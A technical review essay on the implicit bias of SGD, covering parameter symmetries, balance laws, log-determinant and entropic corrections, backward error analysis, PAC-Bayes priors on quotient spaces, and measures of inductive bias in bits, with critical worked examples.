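In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. This is an example of a parameter symmetry, and the weight settings that a symmetry connects form an orbit. The loss is the same everywhere on an orbit, whatever the data, so it doesn't determine where on the orbit training ends. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that SGD settles at particular points on each orbit, and that the geometry around these points favours some functions over others. The correction it proposes depends only on how the weights combine to give the function, so one can calculate it without training a network.

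### From a symmetry to an extra term in the loss

Suppose a model computes its single coefficient $\theta$ as the product $uv$ of two positive weights. Multiplying $u$ by any positive number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so each orbit is a hyperbola $uv=\theta$. The balanced choice $u=v=\sqrt\theta$ picks one point from each hyperbola, and these points form a diagonal line.

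We can measure how much volume belongs to each point of the line by the width of the thin strip where $|\chi|<\epsilon$, for a function $\chi$ that is zero on the line. This width is about $2\epsilon/|\nabla\chi|$, so the strip is narrow where $\chi$ changes steeply. For $\chi=(u^2-v^2)/2$, the gradient $(u,-v)$ has length $\sqrt{2\theta}$ on the line, so the strip narrows as $\theta$ grows, and small coefficients receive more volume.

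Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, state the general result, which they credit to earlier work with colleagues. A symmetry with $m$ independent directions needs $m$ constraints $\chi_1,\dots,\chi_m$. On the surface where all of them are zero, the stationary density is

$$p\propto e^{-\beta L/\sigma^2}\,(\det G)^{-1/2},\qquad G_{ij}=\nabla\chi_i\cdot\nabla\chi_j ,$$

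where $\sigma^2/\beta$ plays the part of the temperature. Taking the logarithm gives the effective loss

$$L_{\text{eff}}=L+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\log\det G .$$

In the example, $G=2\theta$, so the extra term is $(\sigma^2/2\beta)\log 2\theta$, which tends to $-\infty$ as $\theta$ goes to zero. In a model with many such coefficients, the term favours solutions in which most of them are close to zero.

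This density is per unit of length along the line. The distance from the origin is $\sqrt{2\theta}$, so a unit of $\theta$ covers a length of $1/\sqrt{2\theta}$. Multiplying by this factor gives a density of $1/(2\theta)$ per unit of $\theta$ and doubles the coefficient of $\log\theta$ in the effective loss from $\sigma^2/2\beta$ to $\sigma^2/\beta$. Both densities describe the same distribution, provided one states the reference measure. Aladrah and colleagues use the density per unit of $\theta$, while Aladrah and Anselmi use the density per unit of length.

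### The same line with different corrections

Other functions are also zero exactly on the line $u=v$. One is the distance from the line, $(u-v)/\sqrt2$, and another is $\log(u/v)$. Each defines a strip of a different shape around the same points:

| Constraint | Density per unit of length | Density per unit of $\theta$ | Weight of $\theta$ from 0.01 to 0.02, relative to 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
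| $(u^2-v^2)/2=0$ | $\theta^{-1/2}$ | $\theta^{-1}$ | 1 |
| $(u-v)/\sqrt2=0$ | constant | $\theta^{-1/2}$ | 0.1 |
| $\log(u/v)=0$ | $\theta^{1/2}$ | constant | 0.01 |

If the constraint function is $c=\log(u/v)$, the strip is a wedge that widens away from the origin, and $du\,dv$ becomes $\tfrac12\,d\theta\,dc$. The density is then uniform in $\theta$ and the bias vanishes. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox: the result of conditioning on an event of probability zero depends on which sequence of events one uses to approach it. The correction therefore depends on the constraint function as well as the choice of representatives, and one needs a reason to prefer one constraint function over the others.

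Aladrah and colleagues take that reason from gradient descent. They require the gradient of $\chi$ to point in the direction the symmetry moves the weights, which is $(u,-v)$ here. Gradient descent on any loss that depends only on $\theta$ moves the weights along $(v,u)$, which is perpendicular to $(u,-v)$, so $\chi$ stays constant when the steps are infinitely small. They call such a conserved quantity a charge.

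This rule excludes the other two constraints in the table, because gradient descent changes both $u-v$ and $\log(u/v)$ whenever the weights are off the line. Replacing $\chi$ with a smooth function of $\chi$ with a nonzero slope at zero only multiplies the density by a constant. The rule therefore determines which function to use in this example, and applying it requires no training. However, it assumes plain gradient steps, since Adam doesn't conserve $\chi$.

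But the formula given by this rule describes training only if SGD reaches the balanced line and its runs are then distributed along that line according to $1/\theta$.

### What SGD does on and off the line

The first part holds in this model. If $g$ is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to $\theta$, one step changes $u$ to $u-\eta gv$ and $v$ to $v-\eta gu$. In the difference of the squares the cross terms cancel, which leaves

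$$\chi_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta^2g^2)\,\chi .$$

At a step size of 0.1 and with $g=\pm1$, the charge shrinks by 1% per step and falls below a hundredth of its starting value after about 460 steps. If the model fits every example, $g$ is zero for every batch and the charge stops shrinking, so an interpolating network can stay unbalanced.

To find the limiting charge, Aladrah and colleagues hold $\theta$ fixed while $\chi$ shrinks. Every point on a hyperbola then moves to the balanced point on it, so the final weight of $\theta$ is that of the whole hyperbola, not of a thin strip around the line. For example, if $u$ and $v$ start as independent standard Gaussians, the density of their product is only 2.9 times as high at 0.001 as at 0.1, while $1/\theta$ would make it 100 times as high. Aladrah and colleagues note that they don't claim SGD samples $\theta$ with the weight in their formula, and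 that $1/|\theta|$ can't be normalized near zero.

In real training $\theta$ moves too. On the balanced line, each step multiplies $\theta$ by $(1-\eta g)^2$. Suppose the average loss is flat and $g$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$. Then $\log\theta$ falls by about $\eta^2s^2$ per step on average, while its variance grows by about $4\eta^2s^2$. Setting the net probability flow to zero gives a density proportional to $\theta^{-3/2}$ per unit of $\theta$. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) gives an exact solution for a two-layer linear network that contains the same factor. So SGD favours small coefficients here, and more strongly than the volume of the strip suggests.

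The mismatch comes from the noise. The factor $e^{-\beta L/\sigma^2}$ in the general result assumes isotropic noise. Ziyin and colleagues followed the difference $u^2-w^2$ in a model with two weights $u$ and $w$ and the loss $(uwx-y)^2$, under three kinds of training:

| Training | Difference of the squared weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent without noise | stays constant |
| Gradient descent with isotropic Gaussian noise | diverges |
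| SGD | decays to zero |

Isotropic noise pushes the weights along the hyperbola as much as across it, so they wander away from the balanced line. Batch noise never pushes them along the hyperbola, because each example's gradient is perpendicular to it. The log-determinant formula thus combines the volume measure that comes from isotropic noise with the balanced line that comes from batch noise.

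### Balanced gradients and balanced norms

For two layers with weight vectors $u$ and $w$, Ziyin and colleagues derive a law of balance:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\|u\|^2-\|w\|^2\big)=-\frac{\eta}{b}\big(u^\top C_1u-w^\top C_2w\big).$$

The matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ describe how the gradient varies between examples. The right-hand side is zero when the gradient noise in the two layers is equal, which need not happen when their norms are equal. For example, if $C_1$ is 16 times the identity and $C_2$ is the identity, $w$ has to be four times as long as $u$ for the noise to be equal. Equal noise and equal norms coincide only when each layer is a single number.

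This is a way to tell the theories apart, because Aladrah and Anselmi choose representatives with equal norms. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons on artificial data and found that the two noise terms approached exact balance, while the norms of the layers balanced only approximately, which agrees with their law. A theory in which training concentrates on equal norms would have to treat the remaining difference between the norms as an approximation error.

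Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the argument to a wider class of symmetries. They prove that each orbit has a single point where the noise balances, apart from special cases such as a model that already fits every example. They also prove that SGD moves towards this point wherever it starts. The point can lie at infinity, as it does for scale-invariant weights without weight decay. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps instead keeps the charge it started with. In an experiment on matrix factorization, SGD ended close to the predicted solutions, an order of magnitude away from the solution that gradient descent found from the same starting weights.

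Ziyin and colleagues also point out that the essential cause of the drift towards balance is the finite step size, since gradient descent on the full dataset drifts that way too, although in practice they found balance much easier to reach with SGD. They consider the case of perfectly fitted training data irrelevant to large language models, which are trained on more text than they can memorize. However, most of the experiments on the Bayesian posterior and random guessing used networks that fit their training data perfectly.

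### The entropic force

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, express the same tendency as a force. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on a loss $\ell$ ends almost where many tiny steps on $\ell+\tfrac\eta4\|\nabla\ell\|^2$ would end. Averaged over batches, and with weight decay of strength $\gamma$, this gives the effective loss

$$F(w)=L(w)+\gamma\|w\|^2+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\big\langle\|g_B(w)\|^2\big\rangle ,$$

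where $g_B$ is the gradient on batch $B$. They call the last term an effective entropy and its gradient an entropic force.

In the model with $\theta=uv$, the squared gradient is $g^2(u^2+v^2)$. On each hyperbola this is smallest at $u=v$, so the force leads to the balanced line without any assumption about $\chi$. On that line, the entropy term equals $\tfrac\eta2\langle g^2\rangle\theta$. It also favours small $\theta$, but it is linear in $\theta$, whereas the correction of Aladrah and colleagues is logarithmic. The entropy term depends on the data through $\langle g^2\rangle$ and disappears when the model fits every example.

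In a deep ReLU network, every local minimum of $F$ satisfies

$$\eta\big(\langle\|g_i\|^2\rangle-\langle\|g_j\|^2\rangle\big)=4\gamma\big(\|W_i\|^2-\|W_j\|^2\big)$$

for any two layers $i$ and $j$, with $g_i$ the batch gradient of layer $i$ and $W_i$ its weights. Without weight decay the layers have equal gradients, and at vanishing step size they have equal norms. In between, they reach a compromise. The same relation holds between the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron. Ziyin and colleagues compare this to equipartition in physics, where energy spreads evenly over a system's degrees of freedom.

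Balanced norms are therefore weak evidence for the log-determinant because, as Ziyin and colleagues note, weight decay and small initial weights also produce them. Sparse solutions are no stronger as evidence, because weight decay also favours them. On the line $u=v$, the weight decay penalty is $2\gamma\theta$, which is the standard penalty for making coefficients exactly zero. For a matrix written as a product of two factors, the same calculation gives a penalty on the sum of its singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions), which favours low rank.

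A more informative experiment would turn off weight decay, vary the data and the step size, and measure the distribution of $\theta$ near zero. Between $\theta=0.1$ and $\theta=0.001$, a logarithmic penalty changes by 4.6 times its coefficient, while a linear penalty changes by only 0.099 times its coefficient.

Besides balance, the entropic force implies that gradients should grow when the step size is lowered, because a smaller step size weakens the force. Ziyin and colleagues saw this growth in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 after the step size dropped at epoch 100. Their claim that only the entropic loss can explain it is too strong, since SGD with smaller steps can also remain in steeper valleys, where the batch gradients are larger.

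### Designing a bias

If the way weights combine creates a preference for some values of a coefficient, one can choose the combination to favour a particular value. Aladrah and colleagues do this with holomorphic (complex-differentiable) functions. For such a function $F(u+iv)=A+iB$, the gradients of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular everywhere, so $B$ can serve as the coefficient and $A$ as its charge. Each point with zero charge then contributes a weight of $1/|F'|^2$. To favour a particular value, one chooses $F$ so that its derivative vanishes at a point where $A=0$ and $B$ has that value. For example, $F(\zeta)=\zeta^2/2$ reproduces $\theta=uv$ and favours zero.

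They designed a coefficient that prefers $-1$ and $+1$. The derivative $3(\zeta^2+1)$ is zero at $\zeta=\pm i$ and belongs to the polynomial $\zeta^3+3\zeta$. After halving the imaginary part, the coefficient and its charge are

$$h=\tfrac12v\,(3u^2-v^2+3),\qquad \chi=u\,(u^2-3v^2+3).$$

At $u=0$ and $v=\pm1$, $h$ equals $\pm1$ and the charge is zero. The calculated weight grows as $1/(6|h\mp1|)$ near these values.

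The test was an Ising model, a set of 60 magnets that each point up or down. Every one of the 1,770 pairs has a coupling of $-1$ or $+1$, and the task was to recover the couplings from the total energies of 1,062 random arrangements. Ordinary linear regression has too few measurements for this. Aladrah and colleagues trained three models for 300,000 steps with one example per batch, and repeated each ten times:

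| Model | Total error over all couplings |
|---|---|
| Designed parameterization | $3.8\times10^{-16}$ |
| Ordinary weights with an explicit penalty favouring $\pm1$ | $2.4\times10^{-12}$ |
| Ordinary weights without a penalty | 893 |

The design clearly works on this problem. Without a penalty, ordinary weights were off by about 0.5 per coupling. But all ten runs used the same couplings, data and starting weights, and the researchers tuned every model by its error on the true couplings, which would be unknown in practice. The true energies vary by about 1, and the designed model also received random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 on its targets, to keep the charge shrinking once the model fitted the data.

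The result provides little evidence about whether volume is the cause. The gradient of $h$ is zero at both target points, so a coefficient that reaches one of them stays there whatever the batch. Training drove $u$ to zero, where $h$ reduces to $(3v-v^3)/2$, a function of one weight with no continuous symmetry. Near $v=1$, an SGD step multiplies the distance from the target by about $1+3\eta g$. If $g$ is pure noise, the logarithm of this distance falls on average, and the coefficient approaches the target. The experiment did not include a control model that uses this function of $v$ alone, which would test whether the symmetry has any additional effect.

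### A prior with the correction built in

Aladrah and Anselmi ask whether a prior that contains the correction lies closer to where SGD ends. They measure closeness with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average test loss of networks drawn at random from a distribution $Q$. One may choose $Q$ after seeing the data, but has to fix the prior $P$ without using the $n$ examples on which the bound rests. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

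$$\text{test loss}\le\text{measured loss}+\sqrt{\frac{D(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)+\log n+2}{2n-1}} .$$

The bound is tighter if the prior already gives high probability to the networks that training finds.

The first correction removes the part of the divergence $D(Q\|P)$ that has nothing to do with the function. If $P$ and $Q$ spread their probability differently along an orbit, the divergence increases even though every point on the orbit gives the same predictions. Treating each orbit as a single point, which produces a quotient space, leaves both losses unchanged and can lower the divergence but never raise it. This result is exact and doesn't depend on how SGD behaves.

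The new prior multiplies a neutral Gaussian by $e^{-L_\chi}$, where $L_\chi=\tfrac12\log\det G$. It improves the bound exactly when

$$\langle L_\chi\rangle_Q+\log Z<0,\qquad Z=\langle e^{-L_\chi}\rangle_{P_0},$$

with $P_0$ the neutral prior. In their first setting, a model with 64 cosine coefficients, each a product of two weights, learned a function with only three nonzero coefficients from 32 examples. In the second, a small attention layer with 384 weights learned to imitate another one. An attention layer compares parts of its input through two matrices, called query and key, and rescaling a column of one against the matching column of the other changes nothing.

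Both used plain SGD without weight decay, 40 runs each and 20,000 separate examples for the bound. With a neutral prior of standard deviation 20, the averages were:

| Setting | Divergence, neutral prior | Divergence, corrected prior | Bound, neutral prior | Bound, corrected prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine coefficients | 585.6 | 347.3 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| Query–key attention | 2,288.3 | 2,263.3 | 0.3013 | 0.3000 |

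The correction reduced the divergence by 41% in the first setting and by 1% in the second. On the cosine task, it helped at all 11 prior widths tested, from 0.25 to 20.

Part of the 41% comes from starting with a standard deviation of 20, which is far too wide for coefficients of about 1 or less. If the learned coefficients are close to the true ones, a neutral Gaussian of width 0.25 has a divergence of about 327, already lower than 347. The correction removes a further 108 nats at that width, so a prior that favours zero suits this task.

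It is less clear that the theory's factor is the right one. The corrected prior is a prior over $\theta$, but it contains $|\theta|^{-1/2}$, which is the density per unit of length. The effect of other exponents at width 20 can be calculated from the published averages, with the same small cutoff near zero. The factor $|\theta|^{-1/2}$ lowers the divergence by 245 nats, while $|\theta|^{-1}$ would lower it by about 430 and $|\theta|^{-3/2}$ by about 490. Any strong preference for zero would therefore lower the divergence in this experiment, as expected when 61 of the 64 true coefficients are zero. Aladrah and Anselmi also trained a model with ordinary weights but didn't test the corrected prior on it, so the comparison doesn't show that the preference comes from the product $uv$.

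$Q$ is a Gaussian fitted separately for each run to snapshots from the last part of training. The divergences on the cosine task imply a standard deviation of only about 0.0013, so $Q$ describes small fluctuations around one solution rather than the distribution of trained networks over many runs.

In the attention setting, the correction worsened the divergence by 10 nats at a prior width of 0.25, but improved it by 1.1 nats at width 1 and by 25.1 at width 20. Most of this pattern would appear for any trained network, because the prior's width $s$ enters only through $Z$, and with eight pairs of columns it contributes $-8\log s$. This term accounts for the whole observed change of 24.0 nats between widths 1 and 20. Training affects only the width above which the correction helps, about 0.87 here. Above that width, the trained query and key columns are shorter than typical random columns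 from the prior.

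## Corrections written as an extra term in the loss

The entropic force of Ziyin and colleagues arises because gradient descent takes steps of finite size. Backward error analysis, which mathematicians developed for solving differential equations numerically, turns this fact into an extra loss term. The aim is to find a smooth flow that passes through the points the discrete steps reach. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied the method to neural networks.

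### From steps to a smooth flow

One step of gradient descent moves the weights from $w$ to $w-\eta\nabla L$. The plain flow $dw/dt=-\nabla L$ instead updates its direction continuously. After a time $\eta$ it has reached

$$w-\eta\nabla L+\frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. To cancel the last term, we add $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}H\nabla L$ to the velocity. The gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, so the new velocity is again the negative gradient of a loss:

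$$\tilde L(w)=L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2 .$$

After one step, gradient flow on $\tilde L$ differs from gradient descent by order $\eta^3$, compared with $\eta^2$ for gradient flow on the original loss.

For the loss $h\theta^2/2$ with $\eta h=0.1$, a gradient descent step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9, while plain gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-0.1}=0.9048$. The extra term raises the curvature from $h$ to $h(1+\eta h/2)$, so the corrected flow multiplies $\theta$ by $e^{-0.105}=0.9003$. This reduces the error to about a fifteenth of its original size.

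The extra term is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of $L$ with zero loss is also a minimum of $\tilde L$. If there are many such minima, the term can still change which one training reaches. In the model with $\theta=uv$, for example, it slowly shrinks $u^2-v^2$, which the plain flow conserves. But the effect can be small. When gradient descent fits $uv$ to a single target of 1, starting from $u=2$ and $v=1$ with a step size of 0.1, it lowers $u^2-v^2$ by only about 1.4%.

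Barrett and Dherin trained fully connected networks on MNIST with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5 and widths from 50 to 1,600. Larger steps and wider layers went with higher test accuracy and with smaller squared gradients per weight, measured at the point of highest test accuracy. The theory predicts the result for step size. The result for width is weaker evidence, because they define the strength of the penalty as $\eta/4$ times the number of weights and the penalty as the average squared gradient per weight. The number of weights cancels in the product, so the formula alone doesn't imply a stronger effect in larger networks.

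They also added $\mu\|\nabla L\|^2$ to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which improved test accuracy by more than 12%. This result shows that the term can help, but because $\mu$ was a free parameter, it doesn't show that a term of strength $\eta/4$ accounts for the benefit of large steps.

### The extra term for random batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD that uses each example once per epoch. Let $g_k$ be the gradient on batch $k$, $H_k$ its matrix of second derivatives and $K$ the number of batches. Each batch acts on weights that the earlier batches have already moved, which adds $\eta^2\sum_{k<j}H_jg_k$ to the result of an epoch. Averaged over all orders of the batches, this is half the sum over all pairs with $j\neq k$. The plain flow on the full loss also includes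 the pairs with $j=k$. Removing them gives the penalty:

$$\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}=L+\frac{\eta}{4K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|g_k\|^2 .$$

For batches of $b$ examples out of $n$, the average over random batches is

$$L+\frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{n-b}{n-1}\,\frac{\eta}{4b}\,\Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the total variance of the gradients of single examples. The last term can move the minimum. Suppose there are two batches, with losses $\theta^2/2$ and $3(\theta-1)^2/2$. Their average is lowest at 0.75. At a step size of 0.1, $\tilde L_{\text{SGD}}$ is lowest at 0.767, and SGD with a random order in each epoch settles around an average of 0.770. The extra term thus accounts for most of the shift.

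Smith and colleagues tested the strength of the term as well as its form. They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. With the ordinary loss, the best step size for test accuracy was $2^{-6}$, 16 times the best one for training accuracy. They then fixed the step size at $2^{-9}$ and added the penalty to the loss, with a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of $\eta$. Test accuracy was highest at $\lambda=2^{-6}$, the same value as the best step size. When they kept this penalty and varied the step size, $2^{-8}$ was best for both training and test accuracy. They tried only powers of two, so the match between $\lambda$ and the step size is approximate, but they did not fit the coefficient to produce it.

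They found that test accuracy depends mainly on $\eta/b$, as Smith and Le's temperature account also predicts. To separate the two explanations, they took $n$ consecutive steps of size $\alpha$ on each batch before moving to the next. To first order, this has the same temperature as ordinary SGD with steps of size $n\alpha$, but the penalty is only as strong as for steps of size $\alpha$. With the step size tuned for each $n$, test accuracy after 400 epochs fell from 93.5% at $n=1$ to 88.8% at $n=16$, despite 16 times as many updates. Temperature alone can't explain this drop. But repeated steps on one batch also change the higher-order terms, so the experiment doesn't establish that the squared gradient is the cause.

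The derivation assumes that the step size times the number of steps per epoch is small, but at the best step size on CIFAR-10 this product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme, and the derivation does not guarantee the good match in their experiments.

The correction also depends on the optimizer. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives it for Adam, where it involves the sum of the gradient's absolute entries instead of the sum of their squares. For typical settings, it has the opposite sign and makes this sum harder to reduce. These corrections are natural because one can write them down without running any training, but each holds for only one algorithm.

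### Steps too large for the expansion

In the one-weight example, a flow that matched every step would need the exponent

$$-\log(1-\eta h)=\eta h+\frac{(\eta h)^2}{2}+\frac{(\eta h)^3}{3}+\dots$$

The corrected flow keeps the first two terms. The series diverges for $\eta h>1$, where each step jumps over the minimum:

| $\eta h$ | One step multiplies $\theta$ by | Plain flow | Corrected flow |
|---|---|---|---|
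| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

In the last row, gradient descent diverges, while the corrected flow converges even faster than the plain one.

Barrett and Dherin expected their approximation to hold for many step sizes used in practice, but networks often train near the limit of stability. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, describe experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, settled near $2/\eta$. The loss then went up and down from step to step but still fell overall. For two modified forms of gradient descent, Arora and colleagues prove that training in this phase moves along the set of minima towards lower sharpness, even without noise or small steps.

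Several newer flows cover such step sizes. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the curvature in each direction to construct a flow that can oscillate and diverge. The central flow in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$, without following every oscillation. Its correction is therefore a constraint instead of a penalty.

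The original derivation of the central flow was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies the flow as the formal limit of gradient descent when one part of the loss is much larger than the rest. *Edge Flow* (2026) offers a simpler model for gradient descent on the full dataset but leaves SGD and a rigorous error analysis to future work.

### Fitting the extra term to observed training

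When nobody can derive the term, one can try to estimate it. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, choose a family of penalties $R(w,\Lambda)$ with unknown strengths $\Lambda$. They assume that the trained weights $\hat w$ minimize $L+R$, so that

$$\nabla R(\hat w,\Lambda)=-\nabla L(\hat w),$$

and find the $\Lambda$ that comes closest to satisfying this by least squares. Each weight supplies one equation. A second version of the method uses the whole course of training and fits $R$ to the difference between the actual updates and those that the loss alone would produce.

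We cannot determine which family of penalties is right from a single trained model. Suppose training on the loss $(\theta-1)^2/2$ starts at zero and stops early at 0.8, where the gradient is $-0.2$. Adding either $0.125\,\theta^2$ or $0.2\,|\theta|$ to the loss moves its minimum to exactly 0.8. On a second dataset with loss $(\theta-2)^2/2$, the first penalty predicts 1.6 and the second 1.8. Training for the same time again covers 80% of the distance and stops at 1.6, which matches only the first penalty's prediction.

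Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on ReLU networks trained with known penalties on the absolute and squared weights. It accurately recovered penalties of intermediate strength. Weak penalties left too little signal, and strong ones pushed so many weights close to zero that the two kinds of penalty became hard to tell apart in the smoothed form used.

They then turned to early stopping in linear regression, where Ali and colleagues had derived the exact penalty. In a direction of curvature $s$, stopping after $t$ steps has the same effect as a quadratic penalty of strength

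$$\frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t}-1}.$$

For $s=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, this is 0.58 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500. With ten coefficients, the full penalty is a symmetric matrix with 55 free entries. Rudoler and colleagues recovered it from ten models with the same inputs but different targets, which gave 100 equations. One matrix fitted all ten models, so in this case the correction carries over to new targets, though not to new inputs.

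With only one model and a diagonal matrix, the fitted penalty differed from the correct one. Retraining with it still reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly, because ten free numbers were enough to satisfy the ten equations, so the match doesn't test prediction.

They compared single steps of gradient descent on MNIST with an accurate numerical solution of the plain gradient flow, and recovered the step-size penalty's coefficient, $\eta/4$. They describe this as a calibration check for their method, because it compares a Taylor expansion with its own first correction and does not measure test accuracy.

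The most practical case is dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks on MNIST and fitted a penalty on the squared weights to each. In narrow networks, the fitted strength rose sharply at high dropout rates. In wide ones it was generally smaller and stayed flat or fell. The penalty explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. For ten networks with a dropout rate of 0.3, they then retrained from the same initial weights without dropout:

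| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| With dropout | 98.35% |
| Without dropout | 97.86% |
| Without dropout, with the fitted penalty | 97.85% |

The fitted term therefore failed to predict the effect of dropout even on the same data. Its strength was at most about $10^{-9}$, hundreds of thousands of times weaker than the weight decay that Smith and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. It was probably this weak because all of these networks classified every training image correctly, so their final gradients were close to zero. If dropout mainly affects which of many perfect fits training reaches, the final gradient contains almost no information about its effect. The estimates were also positive for networks trained without dropout, which can happen when training has not fully converged.

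The endpoint method is limited at exact minima of the training loss, where inductive bias matters most. There, the equation only requires $\nabla R=0$, which a penalty of zero satisfies.

### Why a corrected loss is not yet a distribution

A flow on $\tilde L$ leads from each starting point to one end point. To get a distribution of trained networks, we have to follow the flow from every possible set of initial weights. The Gibbs measure $e^{-\tilde L/T}/Z$ is a different distribution, and it describes training only if the noise has equal strength in all directions and a known temperature, and if training runs long enough that the result no longer depends on the initial weights. The calculation that produces $\tilde L$ doesn't establish any of these conditions.

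Even when they hold approximately, exponentiating the corrected loss can make the approximation worse. In the earlier example of SGD estimating an average, with $\eta=0.1$ and $b=10$, the true stationary variance was 0.00526, and the Gibbs measure of the plain loss gave 0.00500. The extra term raises the curvature by 5%, so the Gibbs measure of $\tilde L$ at the same temperature has variance 0.00476, which is further from the true value. The finite step size also requires noise with about 10% more variance, which $\tilde L$ leaves out. The log-determinant terms, by contrast, start as densities, so they already have a reference measure.

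### Biases that no fixed penalty describes

Some biases cannot be written as a penalty on the final weights. With very small steps, the model $uv$ ends with $u^2-v^2=3$ if it starts at $(2,1)$ and with $-3$ if it starts at $(1,2)$. A single function of the weights can't be lower at each result than at the other, so the penalty would have to change with the starting point.

The order of the batches produces another exception. Suppose SGD alternates between two batches with quadratic losses $\tfrac12w^\top A_1w$ and $\tfrac12w^\top A_2w$, always in the same order. Compared with the average over both orders, each epoch moves the weights by an extra

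$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}(A_2A_1-A_1A_2)\,w .$$

For symmetric matrices that do not commute, this is a rotation in two dimensions. No function has a rotation as its gradient, so no extra loss term can produce it. Averaging over the orders cancels this part, which is why Smith and colleagues can write their correction as a penalty.

Penalties on the learned function run into difficulties too. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved that in some matrix factorization problems, gradient-based training drives every norm of the learned matrix towards infinity. A preference for low rank can have this effect. Take the matrix

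$$\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where training has to find $x$ and the other entries are known. The usual norms are smallest at $x=0$, where the matrix stretches both of its main directions by 1. At $x=10$ the factors are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much closer to rank one although it is larger. Razin and Cohen suggest that minimizing rank may describe the bias better. Their theorem therefore excludes norms, including the generalized ones called quasi-norms, but not every fixed penalty.

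### Measuring the required bias in bits

One can also ask how much inductive bias a task requires, without describing the bias itself. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, define this amount as

$$I(\epsilon)=-\log_2 P(\text{test error}\le\epsilon),$$

where the probability is over functions drawn from a chosen distribution. If one function in 1,024 does well enough, the task requires ten bits. The earlier *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) uses the fraction of well-generalizing functions among those that fit the training data. With functions weighted by their prior, this fraction is the posterior mass of the good functions, or the probability that guess and check ends at one of them.

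Functions with low test error can be too rare to count directly. Boopathy and colleagues therefore sample functions, fit a chi-squared distribution to their test errors, and extrapolate to estimate the fraction that reach the desired error. They sample some functions from a Gaussian process conditioned on the training data and get others by training fully connected networks from random weights.

| Task | Gaussian process, bits | Trained networks, bits |
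|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The 2023 method gave an upper bound of about $10^{16}$ bits for MNIST, though with a different space of functions. The new values depend heavily on the extrapolation. An outcome that requires 327 bits would appear about once in $10^{98}$ trained networks, so sampling cannot show whether the fitted curve is right that far out. There is a theoretical reason to expect a distribution from the chi-squared family for the Gaussian process, but for trained networks it is an assumption.

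The definition does give a way to express the correction in bits. If the same network has posterior mass $P_{\mathrm{B}}(A)$ on the set $A$ of good functions, and training ends in $A$ with probability $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(A)$, the difference between the two required amounts is

$$I_{\mathrm{B}}-I_{\mathrm{SGD}}=\log_2\frac{P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(A)}{P_{\mathrm{B}}(A)} .$$

If the posterior mass is 1/1,024 and training succeeds in one run out of eight, training contributes seven of the ten bits. The two columns in the table do not measure this difference, because the Gaussian process uses a general-purpose kernel that does not match the network's prior. So most of the gap on MNIST could come from the architecture rather than from SGD.
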